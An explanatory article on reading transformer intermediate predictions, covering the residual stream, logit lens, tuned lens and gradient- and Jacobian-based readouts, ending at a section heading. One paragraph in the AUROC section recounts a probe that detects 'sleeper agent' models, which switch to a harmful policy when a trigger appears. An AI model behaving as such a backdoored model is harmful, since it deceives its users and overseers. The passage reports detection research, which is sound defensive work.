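# Reading a transformer's intermediate predictions: direct projection and gradient-based readouts

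## How a transformer forms its prediction, and what reading it early means

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer passes a text through a stack of layers to predict what comes next, and the user normally sees only the last layer's result. The results in between are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. Since 2020, interpretability researchers, who study the internals of neural networks, have developed ways to turn these lists into words. The oldest method, the logit lens, skips the remaining layers and applies the model's own output step directly to an earlier layer's result. Newer methods, of which the Jacobian lens of 2026 is the best known, use derivatives to measure how an earlier layer's result makes particular words more or less likely in the eventual output. Both kinds of method rank the possible answers before the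 model has finished computing, and their rankings can be quite different in the earlier layers. If either kind also showed when an answer was unreliable, it could warn of errors that aren't apparent in the finished text.

### The residual stream

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a large, fixed vocabulary. The open models in *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, have vocabularies of 128,256 to 262,144 tokens. A model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token of the prompt. It keeps one vector per token position and updates them all at every layer. A model may have from 12 to 96 or more layers, according to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025).

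Each layer makes two updates. Attention brings in information from other positions, and in models that generate text from left to right it can draw only on the current position and earlier ones. A feedforward network then works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, associate this second step with the recall of facts. Both steps add their result to the vector that is already there. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, slightly simplified:

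h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + f_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the vector at one position after layer ℓ, a_ℓ is what attention adds and f_ℓ is what the feedforward network adds. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. Because every step is an addition, the final state h_L is a running sum, and one can cut the sum at any layer:

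h_L = h_ℓ + everything that layers ℓ+1 to L add

Early reading is possible because h_ℓ is one of the terms that make up the final state in this equation. It can go wrong because the later terms depend on h_ℓ. Every later layer takes the stream as its input and may strengthen or cancel what is already there. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do little except remove what earlier ones wrote.

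They also observed that the individual numbers in the stream have no fixed meaning, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would produce a model that behaves identically. Meaning therefore attaches to directions in the space, and a direction need not mean the same thing at layer 10 as at layer 30. They also found that the matrix that produces the output interacts mostly with a fairly small share of the stream's dimensions. The rest are free to carry information between layers, and a method that reads only the dimensions the output matrix uses will miss that information.

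### One question, from prompt to logits

Given the prompt "Is Lake Superior larger than Lake Huron? Answer yes or no.", a transformer starts its reply from the vector at the last token's position. Before the first layer, that vector encodes little more than a full stop. Over the following layers, attention can bring in the names of the lakes, the word "larger" and the instruction to answer yes or no, while the feedforward networks can add what the model has learned about the two lakes. By the last layer, the vector must contain the information that determines the reply.

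Three operations turn it into a prediction. Final normalization comes first: it subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned rescaling, which keeps the numbers in a standard range. (Many recent models skip the subtraction.) The unembedding matrix, W_U, then produces one score for each token in the vocabulary. It has one row per token, and the score of token y is the dot product of its row u_y with the normalized state:

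z_y = u_y · norm(h_L)

These scores are the logits. The last operation, softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. This gives positive numbers that add up to 1, which are the model's probabilities for the next token.

Suppose, with invented figures, that "Yes" gets a logit of 14.2 and "No" a logit of 12.7, and that softmax gives them probabilities of 0.56 and 0.125. The remaining 0.315 goes to tokens such as "Lake" or "The", which would open a longer reply. These tokens are mostly a distraction for a yes/no question. A label set restricts the reading to a short list of candidate answers, such as {Yes, No} for this question or {A, B, C, D} for a multiple-choice test. The label margin is one label's score minus another's, so "Yes" leads "No" by 14.2 − 12.7 = 1.5. Softmax over the two labels alone turns that margin into a probability of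 0.82 for "Yes".

The margin has a convenient form:

margin = (u_yes − u_no) · norm(h_L)

So only one direction in the residual stream matters for the model's final choice between the two labels. Since h_L is a sum, we can split the margin into contributions from different layers if we hold the scale of the final normalization fixed. Barez and colleagues leave normalization out of their formulas for a related reason. For a fixed input, it is close to a simple rescaling that the neighbouring weights can mostly absorb.

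Suppose that in a 32-layer model, the token's starting vector and the first 20 layers together contribute −0.3 to the margin, and the last 12 layers contribute +1.8. Applying the output matrix after layer 20 would then show a slight preference for "No". From this margin alone, two explanations are equally possible. The first 20 layers may have produced a wrong answer that the last 12 corrected, or the state at layer 20 may already have held the right comparison, along directions that the output matrix does not use, and the last 12 layers only converted it into the word "Yes".

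### Derivatives, gradients and Jacobians

Derivatives are one way to account for the later layers. A derivative measures how far the output moves per unit of a small change in the input. When the input is a vector and the output is a single number, such as a label margin, there is one derivative for each entry of the vector. The list of these derivatives is the gradient, which points in the direction in which a small step raises the output fastest. When the output is also a vector, each of its entries has a gradient, and stacking these gradients as rows gives a matrix called the Jacobian. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the Jacobian of h_L with respect to h_ℓ has about 16.8 million entries. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, can compute these entries without changing the input numbers one at a time.

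A toy model shows how the gradient differs from a direct reading. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, h_ℓ = (a, b). The output matrix takes the first number as the margin for "Yes" over "No" and ignores the second. The later layers add b² to the first number, so the final margin is a + b². At a = 1 and b = 2, the direct reading gives a margin of 1, while the finished computation gives 5. The gradient of the final margin at that point is (1, 4), so raising b from 2 to 2.01 raises the final margin by about 0.04. The gradient includes b's effect through the later layers, which the direct reading leaves out.

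The gradient-based readout also has faults, which the toy model illustrates. Multiplying the gradient by the state entry by entry and adding the results gives a score of 1×1 + 4×2 = 9. This score has the right sign but the wrong size, because a derivative describes the effect of small changes, and the state as a whole is not a small change. The gradient also varies with the state. At b = −2 it is (1, −4). If positive and negative values of b are equally common across prompts, the second entry averages to zero, leaving (1, 0), which is the same as the direct reading.

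A local gradient readout takes the derivative on the prompt under study, while the Jacobian lens averages it over many prompts and positions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced this lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which has not been peer reviewed. They argue that a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with the particular use of that concept in the text at hand. Averaging is meant to isolate the general tendency, but in the toy model it also removes an effect that reverses sign from prompt to prompt.

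The running sum also shows how the two families of readout are related. Differentiating it gives

∂h_L/∂h_ℓ = I + ∂(later updates)/∂h_ℓ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, the logit lens amounts to using I alone in place of the averaged Jacobian. After the last layer there are no later updates, so the two lenses coincide there.

### Three questions about an intermediate state

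People may mean any of three things by "what the model is thinking" at some layer, and studying each one requires a different method.

Direct readouts such as the logit lens show what the model would output if it stopped at a given layer. They are exact in the sense that deleting the later layers would produce the same prediction. But models aren't ordinarily trained to stop early, so nothing forces a middle layer to hold its results in a form that the output matrix can decode. Rai and colleagues connect the method to a view of transformers in which each layer refines a provisional guess at the next token. The readout is informative where that view holds, but it can be noise where a layer is doing preparatory work in some other format. The tuned lens adds a trained correction at each layer, so its readout is closer to an estimate of the model's final output.

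Gradient-based readouts show which outputs a state pushes the model towards later. "Later" can mean later in the stack or later in the text, and the Jacobian lens covers both because it averages effects on the current position and all subsequent ones. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers, then switched only in the final layers to "edly", the ending the model was about to write. As a prediction of the next token alone, "orange" would be wrong. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a preprint on the mathematics of the lens, describes the lens's top tokens as what a state is disposed to express across contexts, which may differ from what it leads to in one context.

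Neither kind of readout settles what information a state contains, because a state can contain a fact without pushing the model to name it. In another of Gurnee and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4.5 had to supply the next word of a passage that called for an adjective. The model used that grammatical category to produce "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens at any position in the passage. When the model was instead asked which part of speech would come next, adjective-related words appeared at three positions in the same passage.

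The usual tool for this question is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal states. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h_ℓ, adds a constant and turns the result into a prediction, such as "this statement is true". Unlike a lens, a probe needs labelled examples, but it can look for any property that someone can label, even one that no single token names. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows only that the information can be extracted, not that the model uses it. A sufficiently flexible probe may also compute the answer itself from unrelated features, so they recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random representations. A stronger test is to remove the probe's direction from the state and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If the behaviour stays the same, that is only weak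 evidence that the model doesn't use the information, since it may hold the same information in a second place.

### AUROC

Probes and lenses can both serve as detectors, and most studies grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means the detector separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

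Suppose a detector for wrong answers gives an answer a higher score the smaller the margin between the winning label and the runner-up. Three wrong answers have margins of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.4, and four right answers have margins of 0.6, 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1. The wrong answer has the smaller margin in ten of the twelve possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. The AUROC depends on what counts as a positive case. Some studies look for wrong answers, others for answers that change when something irrelevant in the prompt changes, and a detector may do well on one and badly on the other.

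A simple probe reached an AUROC above 0.99 in an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues recount. The experiment used "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt switches them to a harmful policy. To build the probe, the researchers took the model's average state on prompts such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes" and subtracted the average state with the answer "no". They then scored new prompts along that difference. The examples used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that triggered and ordinary states were so far apart that many directions would have separated them, so this is an easier case than detecting an ordinary mistake.

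AUROC also measures only how well a detector ranks wrong answers above correct ones. It does not determine where to set the alarm threshold or how many alarms will be false. If 50 answers in 1,000 are wrong, a detector that catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the correct answers raises 230 alarms, of which 40 are genuine.

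## Direct readout: applying the output matrix to an earlier layer

The logit lens needs no training, so anyone with a model's weights can use it. It is this simple because it treats the layers it skips as if they left the hidden state unchanged. The tuned lens replaces that assumption with a correction learned from data.

### The procedure

For one prompt, one layer and one token position, the logit lens has four steps:

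1. Run the model on the prompt and save h_ℓ, the residual stream after layer ℓ.
2. Apply the model's final normalization to h_ℓ.
3. Multiply the result by W_U to get the logits.
4. Apply softmax to turn the logits into probabilities.

In one line:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Researchers usually repeat this readout at every layer and position and print the top tokens in a grid, so that each column shows how the prediction at one position changes from layer to layer.

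Part of the second step, dividing the state by a positive number, doesn't change the order of the tokens, because it divides every logit by the same number. Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, uses RMS normalization, which divides the state by the root mean square of its entries. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Llamas Work in English?* that this puts every state on a sphere of radius √d, where d is the number of entries. A state with 4,096 entries therefore has a length of 64 before any learned rescaling.

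Normalization does change the probabilities. For example, if the raw state gives "Yes" a score of 3 and "No" a score of 2 (invented figures), and the state's root mean square is 0.5, the normalized logits are 6 and 4, and softmax over the two labels gives "Yes" a probability of 0.88. If the root mean square is 5, the logits are 0.6 and 0.4, and the probability is only 0.55. Without normalization, it is 0.73 in both cases. The size of the residual stream can vary a good deal between layers, so anyone who skips normalization may mistake a longer vector for a more confident prediction.

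The learned rescaling can also change the order of the scores, because it multiplies each entry of the state by its own factor. For example, if the state is (2, 1), the score for "Yes" is the first number, and the score for "No" is 1.5 times the second, then "Yes" leads by 2 to 1.5. With learned factors of 0.5 and 1, the state becomes (1, 1), and "No" leads by 1.5 to 1. The model learned its output matrix together with these factors, so the matrix gives distorted scores without them.

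### What the method leaves out

Write r_ℓ for the sum of everything that the later layers add, so that h_L = h_ℓ + r_ℓ. To keep the algebra short, fold the learned rescaling into the rows of W_U, and let s(h) be the number by which normalization divides a state h. (This leaves aside the subtraction of the average.) The model's final margin between two tokens y and y′ is then

final margin = [(u_y − u_y′) · h_ℓ + (u_y − u_y′) · r_ℓ] / s(h_L)

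and the logit lens computes

lens margin = (u_y − u_y′) · h_ℓ / s(h_ℓ)

The logit lens drops the term with r_ℓ. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) likewise describes the lens as setting the later updates to zero. Both divisors are positive, so they don't affect which token scores higher. The lens therefore ranks two tokens in the same order as the final output unless the later updates favor the lower-ranked token by more than the existing margin.

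This condition is weaker than requiring the later layers to do nothing. They can change the scores substantially without changing the ranking, either by widening the existing gap or by adding the same amount to both scores. In the earlier example of a 32-layer model, however, the last 12 layers reversed the order, so the lens would give the wrong label at layer 20.

The algebra also does not show how r_ℓ depends on h_ℓ. A part of h_ℓ that adds nothing to the lens margin may still determine r_ℓ. Wendler and colleagues examined how far this is possible in the largest Llama-2 model. Its output matrix spans all 8,192 dimensions of the stream, so every direction has some effect on the lens output. But the rows of the matrix are spread unevenly. A quarter of the principal components (perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the rows vary along them) account for half of the total variance,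 so many of the other directions affect the lens output only weakly.

The assumption is more plausible near the output, partly because fewer updates remain. Residual connections also support it, because each layer adds its result to the stream, and whatever earlier layers wrote stays in the same coordinates unless a later layer changes it. A separate rotation of the space at every layer would ruin the lens's readings, but a layer could produce one only by adding exactly the difference between the rotated state and the old one.

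### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The method got its name from *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post applied the lens to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 48 layers, 1,600 numbers in its stream and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so a token's row is both its starting vector and the vector that scores it at the output. The matrix therefore translates both the first and the last state into tokens, and nostalgebraist tried it on the states in between. The post's version left out the learned rescaling in the final normalization.

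The test text came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the earliest layers, the top tokens were often nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right part of speech or register, and from somewhere in the middle the guesses were fairly good, with the remaining layers adjusting them. After "GPT-3, an aut", for example, an early guess was "oreceptor", and the correct "oregressive" became the top token only in later layers. The readings converged on the model's output, which may be wrong. After "model with 175", for instance, the guess changed from "million" to a comma, although the text continues with "billion".

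Top tokens are a crude summary of 50,257 probabilities, so the post used two more comparisons. One was the rank that each layer gave to the token the model finally put first. The other was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution q stands in for another, p:

D_KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The KL divergence D_KL(p‖q) is zero when p and q are identical and large when q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under p. It is not symmetric. If p gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and q gives them 0.5 each, D_KL(p‖q) is 0.37 with natural logarithms, while D_KL(q‖p) is 0.51.

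This asymmetry led to a correction. With the final output as p, the readings jumped towards the output after the first layer and then approached it smoothly, so nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 discards the input tokens almost at once and works on predictions from then on. Two commenters objected that KL divergence is not a distance, so a state close to the output may also be close to the input. The updated post therefore used the input as p. Since the input distribution gives almost all its probability to a single token, this effectively measures how probable that token is at each layer. The jump remained but was far smaller, and input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a list of 50,000.

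A test with a rare word supported the same conclusion. When a phrase from earlier in the text recurred, GPT-2 correctly predicted that "plasma" would follow again, but the lens ranked the word high only in the last few layers. At the position where "plasma" had first appeared, however, the word kept a strikingly high rank. The model had evidently stored the word there and retrieved it late, so the information was in the model even though the middle layers' predictions did not show it.

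nostalgebraist suggested that the lens worked because of residual connections and weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights during training. This penalty favours many small changes over one big one. Ten steps of 0.1 have a sum of squares of 0.1, while a single step of 1 has a sum of squares of 1. A model trained this way should therefore change its state gradually. The explanation is reasonable, but nostalgebraist did not test it, and the post's evidence is a handful of passages in one family of models.

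Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) had published much the same technique some months earlier in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, as a commenter on the post later noted. They applied the output layer of BERT, a Google model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides, to its intermediate states. This mostly gave back the input sentence, and in most of the models they tried, over 80 per cent of the tokens were correct at the intermediate layers. GPT-2's layers look more like the next word because GPT-2 is trained to predict the next word. BERT is trained to restore the word at the same position, so for an unmasked sentence the input and the correct output are the same, and the readout cannot show which of the two a state represents.

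Kao and colleagues also doubted that the architecture alone explains the effect. The base and large versions of BERT both have residual connections and normalization, yet reconstructions from the early layers of the large version were much less accurate. The plain logit lens also worked poorly on several later models, which is further reason for doubt. nostalgebraist tried keeping the last layer in the readout for the GPT-Neo family, but Belrose and colleagues judged this only partly successful.

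### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues traced the trouble to two features of the skipped layers. Their updates need not average out to zero, so a model may rely on them to shift every state by roughly the same amount. And the format of the stream drifts: the further apart two layers are, the less alike the patterns of variation in their states. The tuned lens corrects for both with an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector:

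tuned lens at layer ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The vector b_ℓ represents the average update from later layers, and the matrix A_ℓ converts layer ℓ's format into the last layer's. Each layer has its own A_ℓ and b_ℓ. Training starts with A_ℓ as the identity matrix and b_ℓ at zero, which is equivalent to the logit lens.

The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to reduce the average of D_KL(p‖q) over the positions in a large sample of ordinary text, where p is the model's final distribution and q is the lens's distribution. The lens is trained to match the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If it were trained on the true next words instead, it could learn to make predictions that the model itself never makes.

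"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tested the tuned lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters and found that it came much closer to the final output than the logit lens did. The paper also checked whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. In Pythia 410M, a small open model, it searched for the directions whose removal from the state at layer 18 changed the lens's output most. It then removed each direction from the model's own computation by setting the state's component along it to its average value. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. This is good evidence that the tuned lens doesn't rely on features irrelevant to the model, but it doesn't show whether the lens combines the relevant features as the model does.

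Both lenses suit the pre-LayerNorm design, which most current models use. In this design, each layer normalizes its own input and leaves the running sum untouched. Models with the older design, such as BERT, normalize the running sum itself after each addition, so their final state is no longer a plain sum of the updates.

### Cost and data

| Method | Text needed | Work to prepare it | Work per reading |
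|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | None | One multiplication by W_U |
| Tuned lens | About 65.5 million tokens | 250 training steps | The same, plus a d × d multiplication |
| Jacobian lens | 128,000 tokens | One backward pass per entry of the stream, for each text | The same, plus a d × d multiplication |

Readings take little compute in all three cases. In the smallest Llama-2 model, which has 4,096 numbers in the stream and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, applying W_U takes 131 million multiplications, about 2 per cent of the work of running the model on one token. The extra matrix adds another 17 million.

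The methods differ in the preparation they require. Belrose and colleagues could train a full set of tuned lenses in under an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs. They kept the model's own W_U for every layer because learning a new output matrix for each one took considerably more training and often gave worse results. The Jacobian lens needs about 500 times less text but much more computation per text. For a stream of 4,096 numbers, the 1,000 texts that Gurnee and colleagues used would require about 4.1 million backward passes. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, they found that ten texts were enough to beat the two other lenses on their tests.

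A tuned lens can also remain useful after its model is trained further. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA. On a set of assistant conversations, it did about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

### Why the tuned lens may skip ahead to the answer

FAR and EleutherAI's software documentation, *Tuned Lens*, describes the method's output as the "best prediction" available from a layer's state. Strictly, it is the best prediction of the model's final output that an affine map can make. Predicting the final output is a drawback for anyone who wants to see the model's intermediate steps.

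The objective shows why. The KL divergence splits into two parts:

D_KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log p(y) − Σ_y p(y) log q(y)

The lens doesn't affect the first sum, so training can reduce the loss only through the second. Suppose a question describes Mars without naming it and asks for the planet's colour, and the model's final output gives "red" a probability of 0.95. Halfway through the layers, the model's state may clearly represent Mars. If the lens reflects this by giving 0.8 to "Mars" and 0.05 to "red", the "red" term adds 2.85 to the loss, compared with 0.21 if the lens gives "red" 0.8. Giving probability to "Mars" barely reduces the loss, because the final output gives "Mars" almost no probability.

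An affine map is flexible enough to carry out the last step of a computation by itself. It can use the direction for Mars to raise the scores of all words associated with Mars, and the direction for "the answer is a colour" to raise the scores of all colour words. "Red" gets both increases and scores highest, perhaps many layers before the model has combined the two pieces of information.

Gurnee and colleagues report this behaviour in Sonnet 4.5. On a question with "Mars" as an intermediate step and "red" as the answer, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but before about 58 per cent of the model's depth it showed only fragments of words. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 per cent onwards, and "Mars" appeared at lower ranks in some of its readings.

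They then assembled six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a known concept that appeared in neither the question nor the answer, and scored how high each lens ranked that concept. The tuned lens came last. It did worst on two sets where the next token at the chosen position was only a full stop or a line break, so an accurate prediction of the output contained no useful information. In the first third of the model, almost all of its advantage over the logit lens in predicting the output came from the constant b_ℓ, which is the same for every prompt and so does not reflect a better reading of the state.

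Wendler and colleagues had foreseen the problem two years earlier. When Llama-2 translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the logit lens showed the English "flower" in the middle layers and the Chinese word only near the end. They avoided the tuned lens because they expected its training to "optimize away" the English stage, but they did not test this.

The criticism is probably right for tasks with a distinct intermediate step, because the mechanism is simple. It is less certain how much the Jacobian lens improves on the plain logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues compared their own method with alternatives on Anthropic's models, while a LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers compared. Both results may be correct, since the replication used a lens fitted on at most 150 texts and GPT-2 is a far smaller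 model than Sonnet 4.5. On Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens predicted the next token most accurately of the three at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was less accurate than even the logit lens through most of the model.

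## Gradient-based readout: measuring how a layer pushes the output

The tuned lens is trained on examples to approximate what the layers it skips usually output. A gradient-based readout doesn't need this training because backpropagation can run through those layers.

### The local gradient readout

A local gradient readout scores a label y at one layer and position in three steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt, and save h_ℓ and the final logit z_y.
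2. Backpropagate from z_y to h_ℓ. This gives the gradient g_y = ∂z_y/∂h_ℓ.
3. Multiply the gradient by the state entry by entry and add the results.

score of y = g_y · h_ℓ

For two labels, one backward pass from the label margin is enough, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients.

The score comes from the first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with its tangent. If h′ is a state close to h_ℓ and the rest of the prompt stays the same, then

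z_y(h′) ≈ z_y(h_ℓ) + g_y · (h′ − h_ℓ) = [z_y(h_ℓ) − g_y · h_ℓ] + g_y · h′

The term in square brackets does not depend on h′. It is the tangent's value at a state of all zeros, and the score omits it. In the earlier toy model, where the final margin is a + b², the score at a = 1 and b = 2 was 9 and the true margin was 5, so the omitted constant is 5 − 9 = −4.

Each label has its own constant, so dropping the constants can change the ranking. In the Lake Superior example, the final logits were 14.2 for "Yes" and 12.7 for "No". If the constants are 11.2 and 7.7, the scores are 3 and 5, and the readout ranks "No" first. Keeping the constants would not help. The expansion is exact at h′ = h_ℓ, so each label's constant and score add up to its final logit, and the readout would show the model's final answer at every layer.

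Local derivatives are accurate for small changes. In the preprint *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) moved the states of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters along random directions, and the output changes they calculated from the derivatives closely matched the ones they observed. A readout applies the approximation to the whole state, which goes beyond a small change. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses derivatives from a single prompt for a related purpose, to measure how strongly each input token influences chosen logits.

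The readout also depends on whether one differentiates a logit or a probability. Shafran and Geva write the first-order change in the probability of a set of tokens as a product of three factors. One factor is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the set's total probability. This factor is 0.5 at P = 0.5 but only about 0.1 at P = 0.99. Unlike the gradient of the label margin, the gradient of a probability therefore tends to shrink as the model becomes certain, even if the state pushes just as hard.

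### Why the score vanishes at the last layer

At the last layer there is nothing left to approximate, so the local score ought to reproduce the model's own ranking. Instead it is zero for every label. The cause is the final normalization. With the learned rescaling folded into u_y again, the final logit under RMS normalization is

z_y = u_y · h_L / s(h_L)

where s(h_L) is the root mean square of the entries of h_L. Doubling h_L doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the logit stays the same. Mathematicians call a function homogeneous of degree k if multiplying its input by a positive number α multiplies its value by α^k. Euler's theorem states that the gradient of such a function times its input equals k times its value. The logit has degree 0, so

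(∂z_y/∂h_L) · h_L = 0

A state with two entries shows the cancellation. Let the margin for "Yes" be the first entry divided by the length of the state, which differs from the root mean square only by a constant factor. At h_L = (3, 4), the length is 5 and the margin is 0.6, a clear preference for "Yes". The gradient is (0.128, −0.096), because raising the first entry increases the margin, while raising the second only lengthens the state and so reduces the margin. The score is 3 × 0.128 − 4 × 0.096 = 0.

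*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) proves the general result for any differentiable loss computed after the final normalization, including when that normalization is LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average. The paper is about training, where the result means that a model cannot reduce its loss simply by making its last state longer.

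Real models add a small number ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, so the product is z_y × ε/(m + ε) rather than exactly zero, where m is the mean square of the entries. With m = 1 and ε = 0.000001, the product is about a millionth of the logit. In exact arithmetic, these small products would rank the labels correctly, but rounding errors can easily exceed them.

Researchers who trace predictions back to inputs knew of the problem before the Jacobian lens existed. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) describes a "relevance collapse" when gradient-times-input scores pass through LayerNorm, which is worst when LayerNorm's ε is small compared with the variance. Integrated gradients, a common remedy for the faults of a single gradient, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input. *LibraGrad* (2024), a paper on vision transformers, proves that this also fails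 if the baseline is zero, because every point on the path is then a rescaled copy of the input and contributes almost nothing.

The problem extends beyond the last layer. Let m be the state just before the last feedforward step, which adds an update f, so that h_L = m + f. Because the step normalizes its input, lengthening m leaves f unchanged, so the score of m is g · m, where g is the gradient at h_L. Since g · h_L = 0, this score equals −g · f, the negative of the last step's first-order effect.

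For example, let m = (1, 4) and f = (2, 0), which gives the same final state (3, 4) as before. The normalized margin is 0.24 before the step and 0.6 after it, so the state favours "Yes" throughout. But the score of m is 1 × 0.128 − 4 × 0.096 = −0.256, which favours "No". A naive gradient readout of a late layer may therefore be wrong for reasons unrelated to the model's reasoning.

### Two ways to remove the problem

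One solution is to differentiate the final state before normalization. The backward pass starts from u_y at h_L, and the score becomes

u_y · (∂h_L/∂h_ℓ) h_ℓ

At the last layer the derivative is the identity matrix, so the score is u_y · h_L, which ranks the labels in the same order as the model does. In the example above, m gets a score of +1, in favour of "Yes". The logit lens gives the same score before normalization. The last feedforward step is homogeneous of degree 0 as well, so its derivative contributes nothing when multiplied by m.

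The other solution is to treat s(h_L) as a fixed number during the backward pass. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) does this with a "detach" operation, which stops derivatives from flowing through a quantity without changing its value. The normalization layer then becomes linear, and gradient times input works as intended. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that this method is widely used in direct logit attribution, which splits a logit into contributions from different parts of a model.

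If only the final normalization is fixed, the two solutions rank the labels identically, because their scores differ by a positive factor, s(h_L), that is the same for every label. Fixing the normalizations inside the skipped layers changes more, because they are part of ∂h_L/∂h_ℓ. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) recommends fixing the factor when measuring the importance of a model's components. When one component shrinks, normalization scales up all the others. An ordinary gradient includes this compensation, so it understates the component's direct contribution.

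*READ* (2026), a paper on video models, takes the opposite view. It argues that the ordinary gradient is right to give no credit to a token that only lengthens the residual stream, because such a token leaves the logit unchanged. Over the range of logits in its tests, the gradient removed 32 to 44 per cent of the readout direction. *READ* also averages the gradient over the path of each layer's update, because a typical layer moved the stream by 23.8 per cent of its length, which is too far for a single derivative to be accurate.

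For individual components, the choice between direct projection and a gradient-based readout depends on whether one wants to know a component's direct contribution or the net effect of changing it. Only direct projection can rank labels for the state as a whole, because the gradient-based score is then zero for every label.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) goes much further by fixing the nonlinear terms in normalization, attention and the feedforward activation functions for one prompt. This makes the transformer homogeneous of degree 1, so by Euler's theorem the gradient times the input equals the output. The resulting matrices, one for each input token, reproduce the output almost exactly, which the ordinary Jacobian does not. However, the matrices are different for every prompt, and together they account for the final answer without providing an early reading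 of it.

### Averaged Jacobians for single relations

Averaging Jacobians over examples is older than the Jacobian lens. Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, used it to study how models recall facts such as which instrument a musician plays. They took the state s at the last token of the subject, say "Miles Davis", and approximated the model's path from there to the object, "trumpet", with an affine map:

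o ≈ β W s + b

Here o is the output state, and W is the average Jacobian over a small set of example subjects of the same relation. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, a preprint, show how the constant b follows from the Taylor expansion. Expanding around each example subject s_i gives

β W s + b = average over i of [f(s_i) + β J_i (s − s_i)]

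where f is the model's own computation and J_i is its Jacobian at s_i. The first term, the average of f(s_i), is the same for every subject. If β is 1, it dominates, and the map returns much the same object whoever the subject is. A larger β gives more weight to the part that depends on the subject, and Hernandez and colleagues chose β separately for each relation.

The method works much better for some relations than for others. In the open model OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found that the map for a country's capital matched the model's answer for 87.5 per cent of subjects, while the map for a person's father matched it for 7.5 per cent. They chose the layer and β using the same subjects they scored, so both figures are probably a little too high.

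The constant isn't always necessary. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) used the average Jacobian alone and found it nearly as good as the full affine map for relations between forms of a word. The evidence comes from two older models, GPT-J and Llama-7b.

Rohweder and colleagues also built an "entity lens", which averages Jacobians over entities of one type in the prompt "{} is known for" and needs no information about the relation. One version applies each Jacobian to s − s_i, the difference between the subject and a reference entity, and its readings depend heavily on the choice of references. A French subject's reading moves towards "French" when the reference is a Spanish person, but away from it when the reference is another French person. The other version avoids this by applying the Jacobians to s alone, which in effect uses a state of all zeros as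 the reference.

### The Jacobian lens

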